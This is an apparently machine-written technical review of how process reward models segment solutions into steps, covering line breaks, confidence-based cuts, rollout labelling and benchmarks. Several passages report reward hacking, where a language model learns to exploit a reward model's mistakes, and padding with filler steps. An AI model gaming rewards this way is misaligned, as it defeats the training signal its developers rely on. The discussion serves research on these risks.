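# Automatic and adaptive step segmentation for process reward models

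## How a process reward model scores a solution, and where step boundaries enter

A process reward model (PRM) scores a language model's worked solution at intermediate points, not only at the end. Researchers build PRMs mostly for mathematics and programming, where solutions run over many lines and an early error can invalidate everything after it. Scoring a solution in steps requires deciding where each step ends, usually at a line break. Researchers have also proposed cutting where the model that wrote the solution was uncertain, cutting at units of meaning that a second model finds, or scoring every token without dividing the solution into steps. They disagree about how much any of these methods improves on line breaks, and it is hard to follow that disagreement without knowing what a boundary does inside a PRM.

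A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a maths question, it usually writes out its working before the answer. A *step* is a run of consecutive tokens that receives a single score or label, and a *boundary* is the position where one step ends and the next begins. The text doesn't determine where the boundaries go, so a 200-token solution can be divided into anywhere from 1 to 200 steps.

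### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as $p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x)$, where $q$ is the question, $x$ the solution and $p$ the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step $x_t$ given the question and the steps before it, written $p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$.

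The training objective is much the same for both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, one of the most widely copied PRM recipes, use cross-entropy, which with its sign written out as a loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ (1 for good, 0 for bad), $r_i$ is the model's score between 0 and 1, and $K$ is the number of steps. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss if the label is 1 and about 2.3 if the label is 0. With $K = 1$, the formula is the ORM loss. Step boundaries affect the loss because they determine $K$. The same solution contributes ten terms to the sum if it is cut into ten steps, but only three if it is cut into three.

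Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a PRM more generally as any function that takes a solution and returns a list of pairs, each containing a stretch of the text and its reward. An ORM is the trivial case with one pair. Under this definition, segmentation is part of the PRM, so the same neural network with two different boundary rules makes two different PRMs.

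### A worked example

*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposed placing step boundaries according to the generating model's confidence. The slides for its presentation at ICML, a machine-learning conference, contain a small example that is useful for comparing boundary rules. Janet pays $40 an hour for 3 hours of clarinet lessons a week and $28 an hour for 5 hours of piano lessons a week. The question is how much more she spends on piano than on clarinet in a year. Clarinet costs $120 a week and piano costs $140, so the difference is $20 a week, or $1,040 over 52 weeks.

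The solution on the slide arrives at 13,520. Some of its lines are missing there, with dots in their place. Divided by line breaks, what remains looks like this:

| Line | Text | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First, we need to calculate her cost for the music lessons. | States a plan |
| … | | Presumably finds 40 × 3 = 120 for the clarinet |
| 2 | She spends 28 * 5 = 140 on piano lessons per week. | Correct |
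| 3 | Ok, now we just need to compute the cost. | Computes nothing |
| 4 | Janet spends 120 + 140 = 260 on music lessons per week. | Adds where the question needs a difference |
| … | | Presumably multiplies 260 by 52 |
| 5 | The answer is: 13520. | Wrong |

The slide also gives the model's confidence at several tokens, which becomes relevant once confidence decides where to cut.

Line 4 is hard to label because it is true that Janet spends $260 a week on music, but the line is a wrong step towards the answer. A reader could accept it when checking only whether each line is true, but would reject it when checking whether each line helps answer the question. This ambiguity is present throughout the literature on step labels, and no choice of step boundary removes it.

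### What people use the scores for

In the simplest use of a reward model, a language model writes $N$ solutions to one problem, the reward model scores each, and the top-scoring solution supplies the answer. Wang and colleagues did this with 256 solutions per problem. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, the solutions of a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave 45.4% accuracy by majority vote, 45.3% when an ORM picked the solution and 47.0% when their PRM did. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the figures were 88.2%, 92.6% and 93.3%. The PRM's lead over the ORM was small, at 1.7 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K, where the problems are easier and the solutions are short.

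A PRM can also guide a solution while the model is still writing it. In the decoding method of Liu and colleagues, whenever the model's most probable next token falls below a confidence threshold, the PRM scores several candidate tokens and the decoder uses the best-scoring one. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) instead revises a finished solution. The PRM scores every prefix, and the model keeps everything before the lowest-scoring step and rewrites the rest. In Janet's case, a good PRM would score line 4 lowest. The model can restart only at a step boundary, so if lines 2 to 4 were a single step, it would discard the correct piano sum along with the bad addition.

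The third use is reinforcement learning, in which training shifts the language model towards text that earns higher reward. An ORM gives one reward, after the last token. Wang and colleagues instead ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward at the end of each step. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself and perhaps a third from the per-step rewards.

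PRMs have not become dominant in this third use. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest type of post-training. In mathematics, the reward can come from simply checking the final answer. Sullivan and Koller attribute the limited adoption of learned PRMs to the cost of step labels and to reward hacking, where the language model learns to produce text that scores well without reasoning any better. *VeriGate* (2026) raises the same concern about reward hacking, since a PRM learns from imperfect labels and a language model optimised directly against it can exploit any systematic mistakes that result.

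### Where step labels come from

Step labels originally came from human judgement. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, as the representative case in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*. Annotators read model-written solutions and marked each step good, neutral or bad. Such labels are accurate and expensive because a competent person must read every step.

Wang and colleagues replaced the annotator with *rollouts*. A rollout is a continuation that a language model samples from a partial solution. To label step $s_i$, a "completer" model takes the solution up to the end of that step and finishes it $N$ times, which yields final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. Comparing these with the known correct answer $a^*$ gives two possible labels:

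$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\#\{\,j : a_j = a^*\}}{N}$$

Wang and colleagues used $N = 8$, as did several later groups. As an invented example, suppose 6 of 8 rollouts from the end of line 2 of Janet's solution reach 1,040. The hard estimate is 1 and the soft estimate is 6/8 = 0.75. Suppose only 1 of 8 rollouts from the end of line 4 subtracts and reaches 1,040. The soft estimate drops to 0.125, but the hard estimate is still 1, so line 4 is labeled "good" even though the solution goes wrong there. If no rollout from the end of line 5 succeeds, both estimates are 0.

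With only eight rollouts, the labels depend heavily on chance. If the true probability of recovering after line 4 is 1 in 8, the probability that at least one rollout succeeds is $1 - (7/8)^8 \approx 0.66$, so the line gets a hard label of 0 about a third of the time. The soft estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, roughly as large as the probability it estimates.

More rollouts would not fix a deeper problem with the soft estimate. It approximates the *prefix value*, the probability that a given model will complete the partial solution correctly, which depends on that model and everything written so far rather than on the latest step alone. A correct step in a very hard problem can have a low prefix value because the completing model is weak, and a flawed step can have a high one because the model repairs the error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing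 Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, that a value model should predict future success, and that rollout labels train a value model under the name of a PRM. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) also notes that rollout methods infer step quality indirectly from final outcomes, and that locating the first error remains difficult.

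Zhang and colleagues also compared the two estimates, on 3 million rollout-labelled samples. Hard and soft labels produced about equally good PRMs when trained on the raw data. They then had a language model judge the steps as well, kept only the 1.5 million samples where both methods located the error at the same step, and trained again. Hard labels did clearly better on this filtered data. They also varied the share of successful rollouts that a step needs to count as correct. The most lenient rule, one success in eight, worked best, and results got worse as the threshold rose. In line 4 above, by contrast, leniency produced the wrong label. A plausible explanation is that a strict threshold mislabels many more sound steps in hard problems than a lenient one mislabels bad steps.

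### Three places where a boundary matters

Step boundaries enter at three separate points, and a system can use different boundaries at each. Papers on segmentation often refer to "the steps" as if there were only one set.

Step boundaries determine where labels are collected, whether by sampling rollouts from each boundary or by having an annotator judge the solution at that point. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at double line breaks and ran eight completions from each resulting step. The number of completions grows with the number of boundaries, so the five visible lines of Janet's solution would need 40. Eight of those go to line 3, "Ok, now we just need to compute the cost", which adds nothing to line 2, so its soft estimate should differ from line 2's by little more than sampling noise. A boundary in the middle of a line would provide information that the line-end labels don't,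 such as whether the solution was still recoverable just before the plus sign in line 4.

A trained PRM has to output its score at some token position. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source reasoning framework, inserts a special step token after each step and trains the model to predict "+" or "-" right after it. Zhang and colleagues replace the next-token prediction layer with one that outputs a single number, and apply the loss at the last token of each step. With either design, scores can also be read at positions that weren't used in training, because the network can produce an output after any token. The decoding method of Liu and colleagues relies on this to score text mid-sentence. Zhang and colleagues also use an ORM to score individual steps, by feeding it each partial solution as if it were complete. Although that ORM was trained without step labels, it located errors better than several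 open PRMs did.

**How scores are combined or credited.** To rank whole solutions, the step scores have to become one number. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, as do Liu and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues take the product in their main experiments; a further option is the last score alone. Each reacts differently to a change of boundaries:

- The product falls as steps multiply. Five steps at 0.9 each give 0.59, and ten steps at 0.9 each give 0.35, even if the text is identical.
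- The minimum can only stay level or fall when somebody adds another scoring position and leaves the existing scores as they were.
- The last score ignores interior boundaries, except through their effect on training.

The best way to combine step scores depends on how the PRM's training labels were made. Zhang and colleagues argue that rollout-trained scores all forecast the same final outcome, so it makes little sense to multiply them as if they were independent, and the last forecast already covers the whole solution. In their tests, the last score beat the product and the minimum for rollout-trained PRMs, but the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a language-model judge. If two segmentation rules are compared using the product or the minimum, the result depends partly on how many steps each rule creates.

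In reinforcement learning, step boundaries determine which tokens a step's reward affects. If lines 3 and 4 form one step and the step gets a low reward, the harmless words of line 3 are penalized along with the addition. Boundaries can also arise without anyone placing them. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of solutions to one question and rewards each by how its outcome compares with the group's average. Sullivan and Koller prove that when several solutions in the group begin with the same tokens, the total training signal on that shared opening is the same as if the opening were a step rewarded with the mean outcome of those solutions. The proof assumes a loss averaged over tokens and a single update per batch. The points where the sampled solutions diverge therefore act as boundaries for assigning credit.

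### What Best-of-N and ProcessBench can measure

Most of the evidence on PRMs comes from two tests. *Best-of-N* tests the first use above by sampling $N$ solutions per problem, letting the reward model pick one, and reporting how often the pick has the right final answer. Two reference points help interpret this score. Majority voting is a baseline that needs no reward model, and a poor reward model can score below it. The share of problems where at least one sample is right is the upper limit for any method of picking one.

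*ProcessBench* tests the steps directly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 model-written solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest step that contains an error, or recorded that there was none. At least three annotators had to agree, and the team discarded about 30% of solutions because they could not. Only the earliest error counts, since correctness becomes debatable afterwards: a later step can follow valid algebra from a wrong value of $x$. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies,

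$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact step of the first error, and $b$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The harmonic mean punishes a model that passes nearly everything. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data had $a = 4.0\%$ and $b = 95.0\%$ on Omni-MATH, which makes an F1 of 7.7.

The two tests can give very different verdicts on the same models. Zhang and colleagues trained four PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter base and changed the labels:

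| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human judgement (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the order of the last three rows reverses from one test to the other, but the Best-of-8 evidence for this is weak. The gap between their own rollouts and human labels is one point averaged over seven test sets, and about 70% of it comes from Minerva Math alone. None of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2, although a perfect picker would have scored 74.7. The safer conclusion is that these PRMs barely differ on Best-of-8 but differ widely on ProcessBench.

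Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so it does not measure how well a PRM judges steps. Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct answer, and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly marks such solutions down can lose Best-of-N accuracy for it. A PRM can also do well on Best-of-N by relying mostly on the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four open PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. Their 72-billion-parameter PRM and an ORM of the same size scored almost the same on Best-of-8 (69.3 and 68.9) but far apart on ProcessBench (78.3 and 38.9). Best-of-N is still a fair test of whether a reward model is useful for picking answers, but a gain on it after a change of step boundaries does not show that the model judges steps better.

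ProcessBench has a different limitation, a serious one for studying segmentation, because it fixes its own step boundaries. Zheng and colleagues noticed that some solutions used double line breaks so freely that the steps were logically incomplete, while others packed several moves into a long paragraph. So they deleted all the line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones, which made the annotators' task uniform. But a PRM whose training steps ended in the middle of formulas is now scored at the ends of Qwen's paragraphs, and may lose points through the mismatch alone. It also can't gain points by being more precise. If it located Janet's error at the plus sign, ProcessBench would record only the paragraph.

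## The case for line breaks and other fixed marks

A *delimiter step* ends at a mark in the text, such as a line break, the end of a sentence or a heading like "Step 2:". Zheng and colleagues find in their survey that current PRMs rely mostly on such marks. The reasons for using them are largely practical.

A string search can find line breaks and other fixed marks without an extra model or any training. The steps still have to be labelled, but that is true under any rule. The search also requires only the text, whereas cutting at low-confidence tokens requires the probability that the generating model gave to each token. Researchers working from an old dataset or the output of a commercial service often don't have those probabilities.

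People can read steps split at line breaks or other fixed marks, because a line or a sentence usually makes sense by itself. A given text also keeps the same steps when researchers change the generating model or the reward model, so they can reuse labels and compare two methods on identical steps. However, ProcessBench found that the size of a step still depends on the writer.

### Why recent work still uses them

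Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, train a language model by reinforcement learning with step rewards but no separate reward model. After each step of a solution, they append a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and measure the probability that the model then gives to the known correct answer. The step's reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

$$C_k = \log p(Y \mid q, H_{\le k}) - \log p(Y \mid q, H_{<k})$$

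Here $q$ is the question, $Y$ the correct answer, $H_{\le k}$ the first $k$ steps and $H_{<k}$ the steps before step $k$. A new step starts at every line break and at every full stop followed by a space. Any fragment shorter than five tokens joins the step before it, which avoids very fine splits. Yoon and colleagues describe the rule as simple and model-agnostic.

This reward is not very sensitive to where the boundaries fall. The gains add up to the total change in log-probability between the bare question and the finished solution. If later gains count in full, the return credited to a step is the log-probability at the end of the solution minus the log-probability at the start of that step. Moving a boundary by a few tokens therefore changes the return only by the change in log-probability over those tokens. Boundaries matter more in the next stage of the method, which compares the $k$-th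 step of one solution with the $k$-th step of the others sampled for the same question, so one extra line break early in a solution shifts every later comparison by a step.

With these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.6% over five test sets, compared with 49.6% with outcome rewards alone. About nine-tenths of that gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition set of only 30 problems. The comparison used only one boundary rule, so it suggests that line and sentence steps are usable but can't show that they are the best choice.

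Many of the same researchers kept the rule for models that reason about images. In *PDCR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) consider three ways to define a step. They rule out headings like "Step 1:" because a model would first need supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions) to write them reliably, and their pipeline goes straight to reinforcement learning. They describe confidence-based cutting as a way to find true decision points but don't adopt it. They choose line breaks and sentence ends for simplicity and for a fair comparison with PACR. Comparability is unrelated to the quality of the boundaries, and it tends to keep a convention in place once early papers have adopted it.

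*PDCR* also offers some evidence that such steps are easy for people to judge. The method depends on separating steps that read something off the image from steps that reason about it. Two experts independently sorted 100 steps into these two groups and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.79 against the experts' consensus.

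The example steps in Yoon and colleagues' *PDCR* also show errors in how the rule splits text. One step ends with "we get:", presumably because the formula was on the next line. Another contains two sentences, the first stating the label "Midnight" from a diagram and the second drawing a conclusion from it. The rule doesn't split them because the full stop is inside a closing quotation mark, so no space follows it. The whole step is then classed as visual perception, even though half of it is inference.

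### Does the choice of rule change the results?

If results hardly changed under other segmentation rules, there would be little reason to use anything more elaborate than a line break. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) checks how much its own results change under other rules. The paper tests whether an idea from psycholinguistics, that good communication spreads information evenly, also describes good reasoning by language models, so it does not study PRM training directly.

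One study splits each solution at double line breaks and averages the entropy of the tokens in each step. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The researchers then compute a global measure, the variance of the step averages across the whole solution, and a local one, the number of jumps between neighbouring steps that are more than three standard deviations from the average jump. For each measure, they sample five solutions per problem, pick the one with the highest or lowest value, and report how often the pick is correct. With double line breaks, the better picks tended to have few large jumps between steps but high variance across the whole solution.

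Gwak and colleagues justify the line breaks by the way models lay out their reasoning and by precedent, including PRM800K, while acknowledging that direct evidence for any segmentation rule is limited. They then repeated the selection with two other rules. One cuts every 2,048 tokens, and the other cuts at words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Three models and three competitions give nine comparisons per rule. The leads below are averages over the nine, in percentage points of accuracy:

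| Where steps end | Locally smooth picks beat jumpy ones | Average lead | Globally uneven picks beat even ones | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double line breaks | 9 of 9 | 10.1 | 6 of 9 | 5.4 |
| Every 2,048 tokens | 0 of 9 (all tied) | 0 | 8 of 9 | 9.6 |
| "But", "Wait" and similar words | 7 of 9 | 7.4 | 4 of 9 (2 tied) | −0.4 |

The top row averages three random seeds. The 2,048-token row uses only one, and the last row apparently does too. Each competition has 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little.

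Gwak and colleagues conclude that their main trends remain stable across the rules, but this seems too strong. The 2,048-token windows can barely test the local measure. Among $n$ jumps, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the average. For any jump to pass the threshold of three, a solution therefore needs at least 11 jumps, which requires 12 windows, or more than 22,500 tokens. Every shorter solution has a count of zero, which probably explains why the "smoothest" and "jumpiest" picks have identical accuracy in all nine cases.

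The global result depends on the segmentation rule. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, uneven solutions led even ones by 19 points when steps were split at double line breaks, but trailed them by 16 when steps were split at transition words. Some of that difference may be noise from the single seed, but it gives little reason to assume that any convenient rule will work. The local result held up better with transition words. The experiment didn't involve training a reward model, so it doesn't measure how much a PRM would gain or lose from a different rule.

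### The charge of rigid segmentation

The main objection to fixed marks is that they may not match the units of reasoning. Zheng and colleagues call this problem "Rigid Segmentation" in their survey and make the argument most strongly for code. Programs are nested, so a line in the middle of a loop may mean little until the loop closes. Scoring every line adds noise and breaks the syntactic context, while scoring only whole functions loses most of the detail that a PRM should provide. A PRM may then penalise a valid partial step only because of where the cut fell. Liu and colleagues also found evidence in mathematics, where few low-confidence tokens are line breaks.

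Defenders of line breaks can cite the survey's own concession that, in mathematics, moving to a new line often tracks logical progress. Most PRM research is about mathematics, so the objection is weakest where researchers use line breaks most. A PRM also scores each step using all the text before the boundary, so a badly placed boundary excludes only the text after it. This defense works for most lines of a derivation, but less well for a step ending in "we get:", where the PRM has to score a claim that the model has not yet written.

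The proposed remedies also have drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues suggest learnable boundary tokens, or PRMs that score at several scales at once. Placing those tokens requires a trained model, and a different model might place them elsewhere, so the boundaries lose the stability that makes line breaks attractive. Merging or re-dividing lines by meaning is less drastic, though it also needs a model. The survey supports its criticism of rigid boundaries with an argument about the structure of code, not an experiment. The argument is convincing for code, but finding out how much harm rigid boundaries do in mathematics would take experiments.

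### Missing and malformed marks

A rule based on fixed marks fails when the text lacks them. If a model writes its whole solution as one paragraph, as it may, splitting on line breaks produces a single step and the PRM becomes an ORM. Falling back on sentence ends, as PACR does, handles most such cases.

A stricter solution is to make the model write the marks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, require a "### Step" heading before each step and enforce it with a format reward during reinforcement learning. To earn this reward, a solution must have exactly one reasoning section followed by one answer section, with no text outside them, and the reasoning must divide into a valid series of non-trivial steps. A solution that fails gets no step reward either. The same parser checks the format and identifies the reasoning tokens,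 so both use the same boundaries.

This weakens the reason given in *PDCR* for ruling out headings. Wang and colleagues start from instruction-tuned models and teach the format during reinforcement learning, without a separate fine-tuning stage first. But their method isn't purely reinforcement learning, because it includes a small supervised term that trains the model on its own solutions that are both well formed and correct.

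Letting the model write its own headings creates an opening for padding, since it could add steps that do nothing. Wang and colleagues guard against this in the step reward. Like PACR, they track the log-probability of the correct answer after each step, but a step earns credit only for raising it above the highest level reached so far. The total over a solution is

$$R = \max_{0 \le j \le K} \ell_j - \ell_0$$

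where $\ell_j$ is the log-probability per answer token after step $j$, and $\ell_0$ is its value before any reasoning. A filler step that sets no new record earns nothing, and neither does one that merely recovers ground lost earlier.

When headings are enforced, a solution with sound reasoning but a formatting slip loses its step reward, although it can still earn the reward for a correct answer. The method also works only for a model that the researchers are training themselves, so it can't be used to segment existing text.

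### Very long solutions

Line breaks suit solutions of five or ten lines. Recent reasoning models write much longer solutions, which include false starts and repeated checks. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured average lengths of 9,775 and 8,283 tokens for two DeepSeek models on five mathematics benchmarks. Suppose a 9,000-token solution has a line break every 30 tokens. It would have 300 steps, and eight rollouts from each step would total 2,400.

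Experiments with shorter outputs largely avoid this problem. *PDCR* caps responses at 2,048 tokens, and Wang and colleagues cap theirs at 2,048 or 4,096, depending on model size.

Li and colleagues keep a fixed rule but make the steps longer. They allow about 350 tokens per step, then move each boundary forward to the next line break so that a step doesn't end mid-sentence. They cap each solution at 25 steps, so solutions over 8,750 tokens need longer steps, about 480 tokens each at their training limit of 12,000. They prefer this rule to splitting at sentence boundaries or transition words, which they regard as heuristics, but the choice of 350 tokens is also a heuristic.

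They use the steps to shorten reasoning. When a correct solution is longer than the median correct solution to the same problem, most of the length penalty goes to the steps that did least to raise the probability of the correct answer. The smaller DeepSeek model's average length fell from 9,775 to 3,486 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. Spreading the same penalty evenly over the steps gave the same accuracy but an average length of 4,676 tokens. So even these rough blocks were enough to separate useful stretches of reasoning from redundant ones.

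Li and colleagues report that very small blocks fragment the reasoning and distort estimates of importance, while very large ones blur the differences between steps and weaken control over length. A moderate size worked best for finding stretches worth shortening, which was their purpose, but locating an error needs finer steps. Janet's entire solution is well under 350 tokens, so this rule would make it a single step.

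## Cutting where the model had low confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Liu and colleagues call the probability of the token it actually wrote the model's *confidence*, and AdaptiveStep puts a boundary wherever confidence drops below a threshold. They argue that a line break is usually a formality, while a low-confidence token is a place where the model had to decide something, so a label there should tell a PRM more. For the $i$-th token $s_i$ of a solution to question $q$ by model $\pi$, confidence is

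$$c_i = p(s_i \mid \pi, q, s_{<i})$$

### From samples to a trained PRM

The method has five stages:

1. Sample 30 solutions to each training problem, remove duplicates and record the confidence of every token.
2. Pool the confidences from all solutions and set the threshold $\tau$ so that 2% of tokens fall below it.
3. Cut each solution at the tokens below $\tau$, and treat the end of the solution as a further labelling point.
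4. Run 8 rollouts from each of these points with the same model, and assign the hard estimate.
5. Train a PRM on the labels with cross-entropy.

For mathematics, MetaMath-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths problems, generated 388,000 solutions to training problems from GSM8K and MATH. Liu and colleagues used these solutions to train two PRMs, ASPRM-L from Llama-3.1-8B and ASPRM-M from Mistral-7B. For programming, where success means passing all the test cases, they trained ASPRM-D on 49,000 solutions from a DeepSeek-Coder model.

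The maths data contain about 78 million tokens and 1.5 million cuts. Each solution averages roughly 200 tokens and 4 cuts, which gives 5 labels including the one at the end. The total works out at about 15 million rollouts. Individual solutions can differ a lot from this average because they all share the same threshold. A solution with no token below the threshold gets a single label and trains the PRM exactly as it would train an ORM.

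Confidence can be low because the model spread its probability over several tokens, or because it put most of the probability on one token and the sampler drew another. If the most likely token has probability 0.9 and the sampler draws one with probability 0.05, AdaptiveStep cuts there, even though the model had little uncertainty about the next token. The drawn token may still be worth labelling, since an unlikely token can lead the solution into an error.

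### Does the uncertain token open a step or close one?

Liu and colleagues write that a low-confidence position may start a new step, but shortly afterwards they define steps so that each one ends with the low-confidence token.

Moving the cut by one token, from just before the uncertain token to just after it, changes what the label measures. Suppose half of all continuations succeed from just before the token, but 80% succeed if the model writes token A and 10% succeed if it writes token B. If the cut comes after the token, rollouts start after the choice, so the labels can distinguish A from B. With the cut before the token, rollouts start before the choice, and both solutions have the same 50% chance of success at that boundary.

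The more likely reading is that the low-confidence token closes the step. This matches the formal definition and the guided-decoding method, in which the PRM scores a prefix that already includes the candidate token. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, does not fully settle the question. In its pseudocode, the retained prefix ends with the least confident token, but its text describes keeping only what comes before the most uncertain step.

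Even on the favourable reading, the hard estimate is so lenient that its labels only partly reflect the choice of token. With 8 rollouts, it would label a solution with token B "good" 57% of the time.

### Janet's lessons, cut by confidence

In the slide example about Janet's music lessons, Liu and colleagues use a threshold of 55.7%. The two line breaks shown have confidences of 65.7% and 83.3%, so neither becomes a boundary. Three other positions fall below the threshold. If each closes a step, the visible text divides like this, with the lines numbered as in the earlier division by line breaks:

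| Step | Starts | Ends | Confidence at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the beginning of line 1 | After "28 * 5" in line 2 | 40.6% |
| 2 | At "= 140" in line 2 | After "music" in line 4 | 47.9% |
| 3 | At "lessons" in line 4 | After "13520" in line 5 | 39.2% |

The missing lines may contain further cuts. In the remaining lines, the filler sentence "Ok, now we just need to compute the cost" no longer gets its own label, which is the advantage the slide illustrates. The three steps also require only 24 rollouts, compared with 40 for the five lines.

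But the example also shows a weakness, because the slide marks no low confidence at the mistaken plus sign. The nearest cut comes several tokens later, at "music", where the alternatives were probably other ways to finish the sentence. Step 2 therefore combines a correct product, a filler sentence and the mistake. The low confidence at 13,520 is more useful because that answer was wrong, although by then the model only had to multiply 260 by 52.

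### Where the cuts fall

Liu and colleagues counted the types of token at which cuts occurred, in solutions from MetaMath-Mistral and from a similar model based on Llama. All figures are percentages:

| Type of token | Mistral: share of tokens | Mistral: share of cuts | Llama: share of tokens | Llama: share of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 3.85 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 6.69 |
| Punctuation | 26.92 | 4.61 | 28.40 | 14.91 |
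| Mathematical formula | 3.85 | 21.03 | 3.70 | 20.24 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 15.39 | 6.79 | 16.05 | 5.66 |
| Conjunction | 20.51 | 29.00 | 20.99 | 23.48 |
| Noun | 15.38 | 11.01 | 14.82 | 7.35 |
| Verb | 6.41 | 5.34 | 6.17 | 5.24 |
| Determiner | 7.69 | 2.64 | 7.40 | 2.99 |

These types account for 83% of the cuts in the Mistral data and 87% in the Llama data. Some of the other cuts fall inside words.

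The clearest result is for formulas, which get more than five times their proportional share of cuts with both models. A line-break rule would rarely cut inside a formula. The method was partly motivated by an earlier finding that many errors in word problems come from wrong calculations or misused words, especially verbs. The cuts in formulas fit that finding, but verbs get slightly less than their share.

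The figure of 2.7% for line breaks is close to what random cuts would give, since line breaks make up only 3.85% of the Mistral tokens. In the Llama data, cuts fall on line breaks nearly three times as often as random cuts would. The count is also a poor measure of how far apart the two rules place their boundaries. A model may write a line break with high confidence and then have low confidence in the first word of the next line. That cut would count as a conjunction or a noun, though it is one token away from the line break.

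For code, Liu and colleagues report that 80% of cuts fall in comments, which they say make up only 19% of the tokens. About nine in ten of those cuts are in comments that plan the lines to follow. According to the slides, this means that planning is harder for the model than writing the code. But in their appendix, comments make up 74% of the tokens and 20% of the lines, so the 19% seems to be the share of lines. About 1.5% of comment tokens trigger a cut, compared with 1.1% of code tokens, a much smaller difference than the main text suggests.

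Within the code itself, cuts are disproportionately common where the program branches. Words such as "if" and "else" make up 0.64% of tokens but 3.51% of cuts, and Boolean operators make up 0.26% of tokens but 3.21% of cuts. Line breaks make up 6.99% of tokens and 11.79% of cuts.

### Is low confidence a sign of a decision?

Low confidence sometimes reflects only a choice of words. If a model gives "So" a probability of 40%, "Therefore" 35% and "Thus" 25%, whichever it writes falls below a threshold of 55.7%, though the mathematics is the same in each case. Any even choice between two wordings triggers a cut, because neither can have a probability above 50%. Conjunctions are the largest group of cuts, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that transitions in reasoning are hard for the model, but synonyms could produce the same count. Such a cut does little harm, but it uses eight rollouts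 to produce a label that should match the previous one apart from noise.

Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. A model that has learned a wrong formula may write it with high confidence, so no boundary falls near the error. The next label can still reflect the error, but steps in the Mistral data average about 40 tokens, and the PRM learns only that something in the step was wrong.

In a small pilot study of wrong answers, Lu and colleagues found that the first erroneous step came after the least confident point in about 75% of cases. They conclude that it is better to intervene at that point than at the first visible error. But the pilot has no baseline, and a point chosen at random would also come before the first error in many solutions, particularly if errors tend to come late. The low-confidence point also need not have caused the later error. A more direct test would compare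 how much the success rate of rollouts changes at low-confidence tokens with how much it changes at other tokens.

The choice of 2% has even less justification. Liu and colleagues take it from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book on human judgement, which they say found that deep thinking makes up 2% of all thinking. Their slides also borrow Kahneman's phrase "cognitive minefield" for places where a person should slow down. The analogy is reasonable, but facts about people don't determine how many of a language model's tokens deserve a label. The practical case for 2% is that it gives about four cuts in a 200-token solution, which keeps the amount of labelling manageable.

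Lu and colleagues later varied a similar threshold and found no special advantage at 2%. They used it to decide where newly sampled branches of a solution should stop. Results for a Llama model kept improving as the threshold rose, and those for a Qwen2 model peaked at 8%. This suggests that researchers should tune the threshold, though it doesn't show that 8% would be better for training a PRM, where a higher threshold means more rollouts.

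### Picking among finished solutions

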